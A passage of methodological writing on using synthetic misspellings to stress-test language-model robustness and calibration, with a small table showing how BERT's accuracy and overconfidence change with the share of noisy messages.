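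A stress test changes one thing by a known amount and measures the effect, so it doesn't have to imitate users. Natural misspellings are poorly suited to this because someone who misspells words in a review may also write more informally, make more grammatical errors or have a different first language. If a model is overconfident on such reviews, the misspellings may not be the reason. With synthetic noise, the researcher compares each text with its own clean version, so the corruption is the only difference.

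Singh and colleagues similarly argue that controlling the level of corruption helps to show which aspects of noise affect a model. They add that collections of corrected errors are good for testing correction programs, but researchers can't use them to relate errors to a model's performance on other tasks. Synthetic noise is also more practical, because natural misspellings are too rare in most texts to fill five severity levels, and many tasks have no labelled set of naturally misspelt items.

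This defence holds only for some conclusions. Synthetic noise is good at finding failures, provided only that a person could make the error and another person could still read it. In Brom's tests, a single typo turned a request about temperature into a request for music. That failure was real, however rarely users make that typo.

Synthetic noise can also support comparisons between models, under two conditions. First, none of the models should have been trained on the suite's operators, because the translation studies show that such training can improve results on one kind of noise but not on others. Second, the ranking should hold across several operators, including some that add, remove and replace letters. If model A is better calibrated than model B under swaps but worse under deletions, the result is weak evidence of which model is better calibrated on users' text, which contains both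 kinds of error. A small set of recorded misspellings is useful for checking whether the ranking also holds on natural errors.

Error rates in use depend on how many texts contain errors, but in a suite that number is a design choice. BERT's results on the Emotion messages show how much the choice matters. Suppose that every incoming message is either clean or has 10% character noise, and that BERT is overconfident throughout.

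| Share of damaged messages | Overall accuracy (%) | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 2 | 88.3 | 0.06 |
| All | 83.5 | 0.10 |

The severity curve is the same in all three rows. Choosing between them requires counting the errors in real messages, and the estimate still assumes that users' errors do as much harm as synthetic ones.

The same limit applies to any setting fitted on synthetic noise. A temperature or acceptance threshold chosen on swapped letters may work better on misspelt messages than one chosen on clean text, but it is not guaranteed to reach its target. A developer can check this with a few hundred messages from real users, sampled without regard to spelling and labelled by hand. Such a sample contains errors at their natural rate and in the words where users make them. It is large enough to reveal a ten-point gap between confidence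 and accuracy, but too small to reveal a two-point gap.
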